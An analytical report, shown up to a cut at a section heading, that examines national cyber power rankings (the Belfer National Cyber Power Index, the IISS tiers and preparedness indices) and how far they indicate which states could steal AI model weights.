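# Rankings of national offensive cyber power and what they show about threats to AI developers

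## What a ranking of offensive cyber power tries to measure

A ranking of national cyber power orders states by their ability to achieve national aims through computer networks. This includes defence, industry and influence as well as spying and attack. Offensive cyber capability is narrower. It is the ability to get into other people's systems without permission, whether to copy information or to cause disruption. Governments keep most of this capability secret, so anyone ranking it has to estimate it from what outsiders can see.

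The rankings matter to AI developers because of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A company deciding how heavily to guard its weights needs some idea of which states could steal them, and a published ranking of cyber powers seems like a natural place to start.

### Espionage and effects operations

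Cyber espionage is intrusion to copy information, while an effects operation is intrusion to disrupt, damage or destroy systems or data. The two often begin in the same way.

In 2010 and 2011, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ broke into Belgacom, a partly state-owned Belgian telephone and internet company whose customers included the European Commission and the European Parliament. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) describes how GCHQ used its own malware to reach the company's roaming routers, from which it could secretly intercept the communications of people using their smartphones abroad. GCHQ moved deeper into the network in stages, and the operation was useful only as long as Belgacom didn't notice it.

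The power cut in Ukraine in December 2016 was an effects operation, and its result was visible without a forensic investigation. Sandworm, a hacking group backed by the Russian state, used malware called Industroyer (also known as CrashOverride) against an electrical transmission substation. It got past the substation's automatic protection through a known flaw in the Siemens relays.

Stealing model weights is espionage. The thief copies the files and leaves the originals in place, so the developer's service keeps running and the developer may discover the theft late or never. *Reconceptualizing Cyber Power*, a primer for an index by Harvard's Belfer Center, lists eight aims that states have pursued through networks, including collecting intelligence abroad for national security, extracting intellectual property for commercial gain, and destroying an adversary's infrastructure. Weight theft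 could serve either of the first two aims. A state's record of wrecking power grids is at best indirect evidence about weight theft.

### What an offensive capability consists of

Smeets counted more than 40 states that had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command by 2022, and at least a dozen more that were planning one. Nakayama (2023), reviewing Smeets's book *No shortcuts* under the same title, reports its argument that only a handful of states regularly carry out cyber operations, and names China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the United States as examples. Smeets explains the gap by how much a working force needs, which he groups into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. He was writing about military commands, but several of his examples come from intelligence agencies, and a state that wanted to steal model weights would need the same things.

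He puts people first, and he includes more than hackers. A force needs analysts who search software for vulnerabilities, developers, operators, testers and system administrators. It also needs linguists, lawyers, strategists, and analysts who know the target organisation well enough to predict how its staff will respond to an intrusion. Sometimes it needs an agent on site. Before the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges with the Stuxnet malware, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic collected intelligence that was used to update and install it. A government may announce how many posts its cyber command has, but it will not announce how good its staff are or where it has agents in place.

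An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software or hardware. It is called a zero-day if the vendor does not know of the flaw and an N-day if the vendor does. N-days still work on systems that have not been patched. Attackers often have to chain several exploits together to reach a target, and the Stuxnet operation used at least four, according to a review of *No Shortcuts* (2023) in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*. Governments keep their exploits secret because a flaw is soon of little use once the vendor has found and fixed it, so outside estimates of national stocks are rough. In 2016, Jason Healey of Columbia University concluded with high confidence that the US government was keeping "probably dozens" of zero-days a year, not hundreds or thousands.

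Even an exact count of zero-days would mislead, because attackers can often do without them. Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at the National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference that "persistence and focus will get you in" to any large network by easier and less risky routes. Smeets notes that vendors of industrial control systems take about 150 days on average to patch a flaw, and during that time a known exploit works as well as a secret one.

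Tools are the supporting programs, such as GCHQ's Belgacom malware, that turn access to a system into something useful. They are hard to test, and the security expert Dan Geer holds that knowing what a tool will encounter in the target and how to handle it is harder than finding a flaw to exploit. States also have good reason to hide their tools, since a defender who captures one can teach others to recognise it.

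Smeets divides infrastructure into control infrastructure and preparatory infrastructure. Attackers use control infrastructure to run an operation, and they generally discard it when the operation fails. It includes the domain names of phishing sites and the servers that send commands to compromised machines and receive stolen data. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on this kind of infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 American presidential election. Preparatory infrastructure lasts longer and includes maps of foreign networks, practice environments known as cyber ranges, and databases of targets. GCHQ kept a database listing the computers of network engineers and system administrators around the world, because those people have access to many other systems. Some groups break into legitimate web servers just to launch later operations from them, which also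 hides the groups' infrastructure on machines that belong to others.

Organisation is the part of cyber power that outsiders see best, because governments pass laws, publish strategies and open cyber commands publicly. But outsiders rarely learn how quickly lawyers clear an operation or how well an agency rations its exploits. Spending is also hard to interpret. The American budget for 2020 set aside at least $17.4 billion for cybersecurity-related activities. The Belfer Center cites this figure as a sign of growing effort in both defence and offence, but nobody can tell from the total how much was spent on breaking into foreign networks.

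Judging states by the results of their cyber operations is also difficult, because the results, like the ingredients of cyber power, are partly hidden. States disguise their operations or let others take the blame, and the Belfer researchers point out that the most accomplished attacks may surface only years after they began. Known operations therefore probably under-represent the most skilful operators.

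### From indicators to a rank

Anyone who ranks states by offensive cyber power has to use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for what cannot be observed. For example, the age of a cyber command might stand in for its skill. An index combines several indicators, many of them proxies, into a single number used to rank states. Some analysts prefer to sort states into tiers, which are groups of states judged roughly equal, with no order inside each group. They then don't have to defend the difference between fifth place and sixth.

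The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Cyber Power Index*, which the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton sponsored in 2011, is an early example and a good one for seeing the machinery, because its makers published nearly all of it. They scored the 19 countries of the G20 on 39 indicators and sub-indicators. To put internet bandwidth and university enrolment on a common scale, they converted each raw value x into a score by the rule

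score = 100 × (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

The best of the 19 countries on each indicator gets 100 and the worst gets 0, however small the real distance between them. The scale runs the other way for indicators where a high value is bad, such as the price of mobile calls. China scored 27.4 for its legal and regulatory framework, 50.9 for economic and social context, 27.3 for technology infrastructure and 33.3 for the use of technology in industry. A panel of experts weighted these categories at 26.3, 25.0, 26.3 and 22.5 per cent respectively, which gave China 34.6 points and 13th place. Russia came 14th with 31.7. The United Kingdom led with 76.8, followed by the United States with 75.4, and Brazil, Mexico and Argentina all finished above both China and Russia.

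The Economist Intelligence Unit did not present this as a ranking of offensive capability, and it would be absurd as one. It defined cyber power as the ability to withstand cyber attacks and to deploy the digital infrastructure that a productive and secure economy needs. Its indicators include Wi-Fi hotspots per million people, smart electricity grids and online banking, and none concerns attack. The scores had a correlation of 0.92 with national income per head, so income alone would predict most of the table. Few readers of the news coverage would have guessed this. Nextgov, in *Study* (2012), reported the results under a headline about who wields the most "Cyber Power".

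Online censorship can count as a weakness under one definition of cyber power and a sign of strength under another. The index rewarded freedom from online censorship, on which China tied for last. By the published weights, that indicator was worth about four points of the overall score, enough to have lifted China roughly level with Brazil in tenth place. The Belfer researchers, by contrast, include surveillance of domestic groups and control of the information environment among the aims that states pursue by cyber means.

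Later rankings came closer to measuring offensive power. The Belfer team criticised the 2011 index for concentrating on digital infrastructure and paying only limited attention to defence, and set out to include offensive capabilities. Its first National Cyber Power Index, published in 2020, covered 30 countries. In *Ranking National Cyber Power* (2020), the security technologist Bruce Schneier listed the top places and welcomed the index as the start of a conversation, adding that people should argue about its criteria and method. The Belfer Center published a second edition, *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, in 2022. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, grouped countries into tiers instead of ranking them individually, and published its first set in 2021.

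### Why Albania can come first

A separate family of preparedness indices measures how ready a country is to protect itself. News reports make these indices easy to confuse with rankings of offensive power. In August 2026, Euronews reported that Albania had come top of a global list, with Czechia second (*Which countries have the best cyber security?*). The Albanian outlet 24 Orë also covered the story, in *Cilat vende kanë sigurinë kibernetike më të mirë?* (2026), and gave the places of some larger countries among the 155 countries and territories on the list: Germany was 13th, the United States 31st and the United Kingdom 42nd.

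The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation, compiles the National Cyber Security Index, which it first piloted in 2016. Lani explains on the academy's behalf in *Building cyber resilience* that its staff check 49 indicators against publicly available evidence, which more than 100 data providers around the world help to supply. Albania's data providers were government officials, and the contributor the academy credits works at the country's National Cyber Security Authority. The evidence in the e-Governance Academy's *National Cyber Security Index* (2026) includes a 2024 cybersecurity law, a national strategy for 2025 to 2030, an online safety curriculum for first-year pupils, a police cybercrime unit and a list of exercises.

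Albania scored 118 points out of 120, or 98.33 per cent. The two missing points are for a public doctrine on military cyber operations. Military cyber defence accounts for six of the 120 points, and a country earns two of those by having a designated unit. The academy notes that this indicator does not measure whether the unit can direct and control cyber operations. Albania's unit is responsible for defending the armed forces' own systems. A state's skill at breaking into other countries' systems does not affect its score.

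Another reason for care is that the academy has helped a government it scores. *Cybersecurity in Albania in a new era*, from the EU Delegation to Albania, describes an EU-funded project in which the academy trained and advised the Albanian authorities after large cyberattacks in the Western Balkans in 2022. The evidence for Albania's score includes an exercise that the academy helped to organise in Tirana in February 2025. Most of the documents are public, so this is little reason to doubt the score as a count of laws, institutions and exercises. But it helps to explain how a government that knows the checklist well can rise fast. Albania rose from 54th in 2023 to 15th in 2025, according to SCAN TV's *Cybersecurity, we climb to 15th place in the world*.

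The 2022 attacks on Albania illustrate why a cybersecurity index is a poor guide to offensive power. Albania attributed the intrusions into its government's systems to hackers working for Iran and broke off diplomatic relations, according to *Albania rises 23 spots in Global Cybersecurity Ranking* in Albanian Times. An earlier table from the e-Governance Academy's *National Cyber Security Index* omits Iran, Russia, Israel and North Korea, and ranks China 48th, one place above Benin.

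The best-known preparedness index, the *Global Cybersecurity Index*, has the same limits for this purpose. It comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, which verifies data that governments submit. According to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence, the index covers national law, technical and organisational measures, skills-building and cooperation. The ministry gave this summary when it announced that Lithuania had climbed to fourth in the world from 57th in 2017. The Internet Society describes the index as an estimate of a country's ability to prevent and manage cyber incidents, and gives China's score as 92 out of 100. Albania has scored 86.51, although the two countries differ far more in the threat of intrusion they pose than these scores suggest.

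### The question for the rankings

The remaining indices and tiers are those whose compilers do try to take account of offence. An AI developer has a specific and demanding use for them. Joyce's remark about persistence and focus applies to large networks in general, but a hardened AI developer, one that has built its security specifically to keep capable attackers away from its model weights, will have closed many of the easy routes. An attacker then relies more on unused zero-days, well-tested tools and perhaps an agent on the staff, which are the things states hide best.

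A national total may also be the wrong measure, because a thief needs only one team good enough for one operation, and a state with modest industry and poor defences might still have that team. The research organisation RAND therefore grades attackers by the people, money, time and access behind a single operation. Belfer and the IISS grade whole countries, and their results are useful to a developer only as far as they help show which states could steal the weights of a company that expects them to try.

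## Belfer's National Cyber Power Index

The National Cyber Power Index scores 30 states on how much each wants to achieve its aims through computer networks and how able it is to do so. The Belfer Center published the second edition in September 2022. That edition appears to be the latest, as the center's page for the index shows no successor, so anyone who consults the ranking at the end of 2026 is relying on data mostly from 2021 and 2022.

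The choice of states goes back to the first edition, *National Cyber Power Index 2020*. Voo, Hemani and colleagues (2020) started with the five countries most often called cyber superpowers (the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, China and Russia). They then added countries with publicly identified state hacking groups and some rumoured rising powers, stopping at 30 because they lacked resources and data. Countries outside the list, such as Pakistan and Poland, have no score.

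The team scores each state separately on eight objectives:

- monitoring domestic groups
- strengthening national defences
- controlling the information environment
- collecting foreign intelligence
- growing the national technology industry
- destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure
- shaping international norms and technical standards
- amassing wealth

Only foreign intelligence, destruction and wealth consist mainly of breaking into other people's systems. Most of a state's total comes from the other five.

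### From raw data to a rank

The 29 capability indicators come in different units, such as percentages, head counts and scores from other indices. The team puts them on a common scale using min-max normalisation, as the Economist Intelligence Unit did in 2011. The best of the 30 states on each indicator gets 1 and the worst gets 0, shown as 100 and 0 in the published capability charts. Voo and colleagues acknowledge that extreme values strongly influence the result. For example, if five states had 100, 300, 500, 900 and 6,000 people in their military cyber units, they would score 0, 3, 7, 14 and 100. The state with 900 people has three times the staff of the state with 300, but both score near the bottom because the largest force is so much bigger than the rest.

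The team averages the normalised indicators for each objective to get a capability score, multiplies that by the state's intent score for the same objective, which runs from 0 to 1, and adds up the eight products:

index score = sum over the eight objectives of (capability × intent)

The published chart's axis is too short for a raw sum of eight such scores, so the team presumably divided the sum by eight before plotting it, which doesn't change the ranking.

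Because the index multiplies capability by intent, differences in intent can outweigh quite large differences in capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state has a capability of 40 for some objective and an intent of 0.9, while another has a capability of 60 and an intent of 0.5. The first scores 36 and the second 30, so the less capable state ranks higher. In the 2020 index, this effect put South Korea 16th overall, although it was sixth for capability, and Singapore 18th, although it was seventh. Average intent scores that year ranged from 16.3 out of 100 for Egypt to 80.3 for China, with South Korea at 39.3.

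Voo and her colleagues took the idea of multiplying capability by intent from older writing on national power and threat assessment. They reason that a capability adds little to a government's power if the government doesn't want to use it. This is a fair way to guess who will act this year, but it suits an AI developer less well, because security for model weights takes years to build and a government can change its intent much faster than it can train hackers.

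Adding up the products favours breadth. A state that scores 30 on all eight objectives totals 240, while a state that scores 90 on foreign intelligence and 10 on each of the other seven totals 160. The second state ranks well below the first even though it is far better at spying. The team intends this, and calls the top states the most "comprehensive" cyber powers. In 2020 it gave Iran as an example of a state that had aggressively pursued some objectives through cyberattacks but scored poorly for its capabilities in norms, defence, commerce and information control, each of which counts as much as offence.

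### The evidence for offensive capability

The index scores a state's capability to destroy an adversary's infrastructure using seven indicators, and its capability for foreign intelligence using eight. Both sets include counts of cyberattacks publicly attributed to the state. One count comes from a tracker run by the Council on Foreign Relations and the other from a list kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, both American think tanks. The Center's list covers attacks on government agencies and on defence and high-tech companies, as well as economic crimes with losses above a million dollars.

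The destructive set also includes the existence and age of a national cyber command. A state with no command gets 0, one with plans gets 1, and the score rises to 4 once the command is more than five years old. After that, nothing the command does affects the score. Voo and colleagues state that the indicator does not assess a unit's track record.

The share of high-tech goods in manufacturing exports counts towards both objectives. Voo and her colleagues argue that exported devices may give the exporter's spies access to foreign data, and that an adversary who depends on those devices would suffer if the supply stopped. Both are possible, but the measure covers far more than computing equipment, and the team concedes that it does not show where the intellectual property came from. A country that assembles electronics designed elsewhere could therefore score well, which may help explain why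 Malaysia came eighth for foreign intelligence capability in 2020, ahead of Estonia and the Netherlands.

For foreign intelligence, the team also counts private surveillance companies that operate in the country and have attended selected international arms fairs. Governments buy intrusion tools from such firms, so this indicator is more relevant to offensive cyber power than exports are. But the 29 indicators cover little of Smeets's list of what an offensive force needs. They partly cover people and organisation, but none directly measures exploits, tools or attack infrastructure.

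The personnel indicator counts staff publicly reported to work in military cyber units. It would normally exclude staff at an intelligence agency such as GCHQ, which broke into Belgacom. The Belfer Center team found no usable figure for nine of the 30 states (Egypt, India, Lithuania, Malaysia, New Zealand, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Vietnam), so it estimated their numbers from states of similar population, wealth and geography, or from related indicators. In 2020, the team said it had low confidence in the accuracy of even the figures it had found.

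The Belfer team set out to use only indicators with data for at least 21 states, which leaves at most nine to estimate. It broke this rule at least once. According to its list of estimates, ten states, including China and Russia, had no figure for the size of their national standards body. Some of the estimates in the first edition were rough. The index counts a low malware infection rate as good defence, and the team used Australia's rate for New Zealand and assumed that North Korea's was zero because so few North Koreans use the internet.

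The counts of attributed attacks have more influence than any other kind of evidence. The team uses them for six of the eight objectives, reasoning that states use intrusions to gather intelligence, steal from companies, watch dissidents, spread disinformation, disable infrastructure and make money. If both counts enter all six averages with equal weight, they make up about a fifth of the overall capability score. The counts depend on what victims and governments choose to disclose.

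The wealth objective depends most on attack counts, and its method is the least clear. The National Cyber Power Index says it used a single indicator, the number of recorded attacks with a financial aim, but its table lists four. Only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran received a score. The index calls Russia's absence an anomaly and explains that it did not count criminal groups, however close their ties to the state. It therefore understates the power of governments that rely on criminals or other proxies.

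### How the team scores intent

For the destructive objective, the intent score comes from five yes/no questions:

- Do the state's military plans or strategies acknowledge that it has a destructive cyber capability?
- Does its military cyber unit or command acknowledge one?
- Does its signals intelligence agency or foreign intelligence service acknowledge one?
- Has the state pursued the objective in more than one national strategy?
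- Has anyone publicly attributed at least one such attack to it?

The five questions for foreign intelligence are the same, except that they are about intelligence gathering instead of destruction. In both sets, three questions are about whether the state admits to the capability, and a fourth is about what it has written in its strategies.

If the five answers count equally, a state that openly describes its destructive capability in every document but has never been caught using it would get an intent score of 0.8. A state that denies everything but has been caught a dozen times would get 0.2. The 2022 edition does not give the weights. In 2020 the team gave half of the intent score to attributed attacks, with full marks for a single one, because it assumed that a state caught once had probably done the same thing before. Under that rule, the second state's dozen attacks would earn it 0.5,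 the same as a single attack would, and the open state would get at most 0.5.

Voo and colleagues designed the intent score to capture the message each government was sending about its aims. They left out leaked and hacked documents and accepted that they might miss papers on obscure websites, since a document that nobody can find does not communicate intent. They added attributed attacks because some governments conceal what they do, and cite China's repeated denials that it steals American intellectual property. But much of the score still measures openness. In 2020 the United Kingdom came first for intent on four objectives, which the team attributed largely to "its transparency on cyber matters" and its record of operations. That year 21 states acknowledged gathering intelligence through networks, but the team found recorded operations of this kind for only 15.

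Democracies have reasons for openness that are largely unrelated to how aggressive they are. The Belfer Center team notes that Western governments have begun to disclose more about their military cyber capabilities, whether to deter adversaries, comply with national transparency policies or influence the global debate. Each disclosure can raise a country's intent score for an objective, and because the index multiplies intent by capability, a higher intent score also raises the value of every capability indicator under that objective.

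An attributed attack also helps a state's score twice, because it adds to the count on the capability side and answers the last question on the intent side. The team then multiplies the two scores.

### The top tens of 2020 and 2022

| Place | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China |
| 3 | United Kingdom | Russia |
| 4 | Russia | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Netherlands | Australia |
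| 6 | France | Netherlands |
| 7 | Germany | South Korea |
| 8 | Canada | Vietnam |
| 9 | Japan | France |
| 10 | Australia | Iran |

Russia passed the United Kingdom because of its scores for commercial gain and destruction. The Belfer Center team attributes this largely to Russian operations in these areas that had become public. Iran climbed from 22nd to tenth. Its capability rank rose from 28th to 15th, partly because of higher scores for destruction and surveillance. The wealth objective, which the team first scored in 2022, also helped, as Iran ranked third on it for capability.

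The other large changes in overall rank came mostly from intent. Vietnam rose from 20th to eighth overall while its capability stayed steady. Its intent rank rose from 16th to third, which the team attributes to defence, commerce, destruction and norms. South Korea rose from 16th to seventh overall, also with steady capability. Its intent rank rose from 18th to ninth, with gains in all areas, especially surveillance, information control, intelligence, commerce and norms. Ukraine rose from 29th to 12th overall. It gained only two places for capability but rose from 21st to sixth for intent, mainly because of defence, intelligence and destruction.

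The National Cyber Power Index warns against reading Vietnam's 12-place rise as a build-up of its hacking forces. It describes each edition as a snapshot and changes in rank as relative, and says that a state usually falls because new public information has appeared about others. Its figures show no improvement in capability for either South Korea or Vietnam.

The published figures also contain small contradictions. The 2022 table ranks South Korea seventh and Vietnam eighth, but the chart reverses them. Ukraine is sixth for intent in the text but ninth in the chart. The 2020 ranks given for Iran and Ukraine are 22nd and 29th, but the first edition's chart has them 23rd and 25th. These contradictions don't affect the top six, but they are a good reason not to rely on a difference of one or two places.

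### Odd results on single objectives

Both editions include charts for each objective, and the team recommends that readers look at capability and intent separately as well as at the total. The table below gives the 2022 ranks of eight states on the three objectives closest to offensive capability. Each cell shows the rank for capability, then intent, then the product of the two scores. The ranks come from the order of states in the charts, which plot scores as points without figures, so neighbouring states may be almost level.

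| State | Destruction | Foreign intelligence | Commerce and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 8 / 1 | 1 / 7 / 2 |
| China | 3 / 9 / 3 | 2 / 15 / 2 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Russia | 2 / 5 / 2 | 8 / 12 / 10 | 15 / 2 / 3 |
| United Kingdom | 16 / 1 / 4 | 4 / 7 / 3 | 5 / 6 / 4 |
| Australia | 26 / 2 / 13 | 11 / 2 / 4 | 7 / 16 / 8 |
| Iran | 5 / 8 / 5 | 25 / 13 / 18 | 21 / 4 / 10 |
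| Vietnam | 7 / 7 / 7 | 20 / 14 / 14 | 29 / 3 / 19 |
| Spain | 17 / 11 / 12 | 21 / 1 / 12 | 17 / 14 / 18 |

Spain comes first for intent to collect foreign intelligence, followed by Australia, South Korea, New Zealand and Turkey. China is 15th. This order makes sense as a ranking of how fully governments have acknowledged their intent to spy, but not of how much they want to. Spain came third in 2020, when the team explained that Spain's military and intelligence agencies had both declared and demonstrated an intent to gather intelligence by cyber means.

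The destructive objective has the same problem. The United Kingdom and Australia rank above Russia for intent, although Russian state hackers had cut off power in Ukraine. The intent score can also change a country's rank considerably. The United Kingdom ranks only 16th for destructive capability, behind Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia, none of which is known as a leading cyber attacker, but its first place for intent lifts it to fourth on the objective. Brazil falls from ninth for capability to 24th on the objective after the index multiplies capability by intent. The final order looks more plausible than the capability order, but it relies on one doubtful measurement to correct another.

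Russia's tenth place for foreign intelligence should worry an AI developer more, since stealing model weights is espionage. Russia ranks below the Netherlands, South Korea, Canada and France. It was also tenth in 2020, but for different reasons. Its capability for foreign intelligence ranked 21st that year, below Estonia, Malaysia and Lithuania, and eighth in 2022. Russia's spies may have improved in two years, but changes in the evidence probably explain more of the 13-place rise.

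The team changed the list of indicators between editions. It dropped broadband speed, mobile speed, the availability of skilled employees and the existence of a military cyber doctrine. It added public awareness of cyber risk, data privacy laws, projects to build other countries' cyber capacity, the size of national standards bodies and a separate count of high-impact attacks. Other indicators got new sources or newer data.

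China's defence score shows most clearly how unstable the results for single objectives are. China ranked first for defence in 2020, which the team remarked on, but 29th out of 30 in 2022, ahead of only Vietnam. Its defences cannot have collapsed that far in two years, and the team's account of the main movements does not mention the change. China still came second overall in both editions, because its high scores for commerce, surveillance, intelligence and destruction offset the fall. The overall rank can therefore stay the same while the scores for single objectives, which a developer would want to use, change greatly.

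### What the team claims for the index

After the first edition of the index, experts at the Belfer Center team's feedback workshops complained that a crude attack counted as much as a highly sophisticated one. In 2022 the team accepted this as a weakness and added the second database of attacks to address it, but said the index still does not measure technical capability.

The National Cyber Power Index leaves out the sophistication of attacks for two reasons. Outsiders cannot judge the technical complexity of attributed attacks from public data. Even if they could, complexity would not show how capable the attacker was, because attackers use what the job requires, and a highly capable state may use a simple phishing email if that is enough.

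These are good arguments, and they apply especially to weight theft. An AI developer with strong security has to worry about what a state can do when simple methods fail. Past operations against less secure targets give little information about that, and the index gives even less because it reduces each operation to a count and a yes or no.

Secrecy is the other limitation that the team discusses at length. In the first edition, Voo and colleagues wrote that deliberately opaque countries would be "vastly under-ranked". The second edition repeats the point in milder words and names China, Israel, Iran and North Korea as states that the team particularly suspects of hiding their capabilities. The formula worsens the problem because it multiplies capability by intent. A secretive state loses points on capability because outsiders cannot count its staff, and on intent because it has not admitted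 to anything. If secrecy halves both numbers, the state keeps only a quarter of its true score for that objective.

Voo and her colleagues anticipated part of this in 2020, when they wrote that a state with high capability and low intent might be avoiding an objective on principle or pursuing it in secret. The first kind of state is no threat and the second is among the most serious, but the index treats them the same way.

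In the first edition, the team recalculated the index with every capability weighted equally and found no substantial change in the ranking. It also found that states with higher income per head and better scores on the ITU's cybersecurity index tended to score higher, though China scored far above the level its income would suggest. Neither check shows whether the states at the top are better at breaking into networks. To test that, the team would have to compare the scores with evidence that wasn't used to calculate them. The index already includes recorded attacks, which would be the obvious evidence to use.

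### Where the index would place the theft of model weights

Under the National Cyber Power Index's definitions, stealing the weights of a commercial AI model belongs mainly under commerce. The index places industrial espionage under the growth of national cyber and technology competence, the column headed "Commerce and technology" in the table above. It limits the foreign intelligence objective to information that is not commercially sensitive, such as military plans, personnel records and the communications of senior officials, whereas the weights of a commercial model are among the most commercially sensitive files a company can own. The boundary is less clear if a government wants the model for its armed forces or its spies.

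That objective covers both legal and illegal ways of building up an industry, and most of its evidence concerns the legal ones. Its ten capability indicators include patent applications, online sales as a share of the economy, and the number of leading technology and cybersecurity firms headquartered in the country. If the two attack counts are the only indicators that concern theft, a state could score 80 out of 100 without stealing anything.

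The intent side has ten questions. Nine are about things like seats on international standards committees, public funding for cyber research, export plans for security firms, and membership of schemes for certifying electrical equipment. The tenth is whether anyone has attributed a relevant attack to the state.

The United States, China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom lead the capability ranking, followed by Switzerland and Australia. Russia is 15th, Iran 21st and Vietnam 29th. A ranking of who might steal model weights would put countries in nearly the opposite order. Countries without strong technology companies score lower for lacking them, but they have more reason to steal because they are less likely to be able to train their own models.

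The intent ranking is more useful. China ranks first, followed by Russia, Vietnam, Iran, North Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The top five probably rank so high because of the question about attributed attacks, since they are not the most active states on standards committees.

In the first edition, Voo and colleagues published their findings on that point separately. They found that 29 of the 30 states were trying to build up their cyber and technology industries by legal means, and that only China, Iran and North Korea had been observed hacking for industrial espionage. This list is more useful to an AI developer than the ranking, and it comes directly from the record of attacks, before any averaging or multiplication.

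## The IISS tiers and counts of cyber forces

The IISS does not calculate a score for each state. Its researchers write a chapter about the state, weigh whatever evidence they have found, and place it in one of three tiers. They began work in February 2019 and published the first 15 chapters in June 2021 as *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*. Every chapter covers the same seven categories, according to Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising* (2021):

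- national strategy and military doctrine
- how the government directs and commands its cyber forces
- core cyber-intelligence capability
- how much the economy, society and armed forces gain from digital technology, and how vulnerable that leaves them
- the security of the country's networks and their ability to recover from attacks
- international influence over how cyberspace is run
- offensive capability

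The IISS uses "offensive" mostly for operations that disrupt an opponent or influence people, and covers espionage mainly under "core cyber-intelligence capability". The intelligence category is therefore at least as relevant as the offensive one to an AI developer worried about theft of model weights.

| Tier | Rule | States in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| One | World-leading strengths in all seven categories | United States |
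| Two | World-leading strengths in some categories | Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Three | Strengths or potential strengths in some categories, but significant weaknesses in others | India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea, Vietnam |

The rules set no measurable threshold for "world-leading". They also don't specify which categories a tier-two state has to lead in, so a state can reach tier two without being especially good at breaking into networks.

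In 2023 the IISS published a second volume on ten more states: Brazil, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. None qualified for tier one. The IISS press release, which appeared in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*, names Germany and the Netherlands as the strongest of the ten. It counts them among the world's leaders because of their place in the global digital economy, their diplomatic leadership, and their membership of NATO and the European Union. It also says that both have gaps in core cyber intelligence and offensive operations, which partnerships with the United States and others make up for. That description fits tier two. The IISS can therefore count a state among the world's leaders in cyber power even if it finds the state lacking in the two categories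 that involve intrusion.

The IISS had a lower opinion of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which use cyber tools for surveillance but have no world-class strengths elsewhere. It also noted that both are rich enough to buy cyber services from abroad. This matters to AI developers because a state can hire a good team without having trained one.

### How the IISS judged British offence

The British chapter shows how the IISS assesses a capability that a government keeps secret. Much of the evidence comes from official statements. The United Kingdom first acknowledged having an offensive cyber capability in 2015. In 2018 it acknowledged using one, joining the United States and Australia as the only countries to have done so. Ministers have called offensive cyber operations integral to modern warfare, and published military doctrine covers the subject in detail, though the main doctrine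 document is classified.

Parliamentary committees reported in 2016 and 2017 that GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence had been running a National Offensive Cyber Programme since 2014. The committees' evidence described a step change in British efforts. The programme was developing capabilities for everything from peacetime influence operations to high-intensity combat. GCHQ was also doing more hacking, which the IISS considers a vital part of an effective offensive capability.

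The chapter's most valuable evidence comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. They are valuable because the British government did not choose to release them. The IISS finds "many hints" in them of GCHQ's sophistication and reach. It infers that GCHQ had pioneered offensive techniques since about 2000, particularly for disrupting terrorists, and thinks it safe to assume that Britain still has world-leading skills in cryptography. But the documents were at least eight years old when the chapter appeared.

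The IISS also gives a lot of attention to how Britain organises its cyber forces. In December 2020 the British government publicly acknowledged the National Cyber Force, which had absorbed the earlier programme. The force combines the relevant parts of GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the Secret Intelligence Service and a defence laboratory under one commander, who reports to both the head of GCHQ and the military's Strategic Command. Either the foreign secretary or the defence secretary authorises its operations, depending on the mission. The IISS knew of no comparable arrangement elsewhere and thought this one would help Britain make the most of a smaller budget and staff than those of the United States or China. This is a sensible argument about efficiency, but it is weak evidence of how skilled the hackers are.

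Finally, the IISS notes that British forces worked with American and Australian forces on cyber operations against the Islamic State, and used the war in Afghanistan to practise combining cyber operations with conventional ones. It calls the evidence on actual capability "understandably scant" but concludes that the evidence "seems to back" the British government's claim, in its 2016 strategy, that the country is a world leader in offensive cyber alongside the United States. The main weakness it identifies is a shortage of money and of people with core technical skills.

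The conclusion is probably right, but it is fairly strong given that much of the evidence comes from the government whose claim the IISS is checking. The Belfer team has the same difficulty, because its intent scores rise when a government talks about its capabilities. An analyst can at least discount a boast or give more weight to a leak, which a fixed list of yes/no questions doesn't allow.

Some of the chapter is now out of date. The IISS noted in 2021 that Britain, unlike the United States, had no unified military cyber command. Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025) describes how the government's 2025 defence review set up a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to bring together the armed forces' cyber, electromagnetic and information operations. In November 2026 Britain disclosed that it had carried out offensive operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to International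 Business Times' *Britain Confirms Cyber Operations Against 4 US Adversaries* (2026). An analyst using the same method today would have more official evidence to cite, though neither event shows that British hackers have become more skilful.

Evidence of this quality is scarce for most other states. The IISS acknowledged the problem in *China's Cyber Influencing and Interference* (2022), a chapter from a later study of great-power cyber campaigns. Most public information about Chinese operations comes from the US government and American companies, which tend to publish only what suits their political or commercial purposes. No Chinese journalism matches the reporting on American operations, and retired Chinese officials have not written significant memoirs about their country's operations. The IISS therefore relies mostly on victims' accounts for China, with fewer of the inside accounts that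 partly inform its view of the United States and Britain.

### What the IISS found about other states

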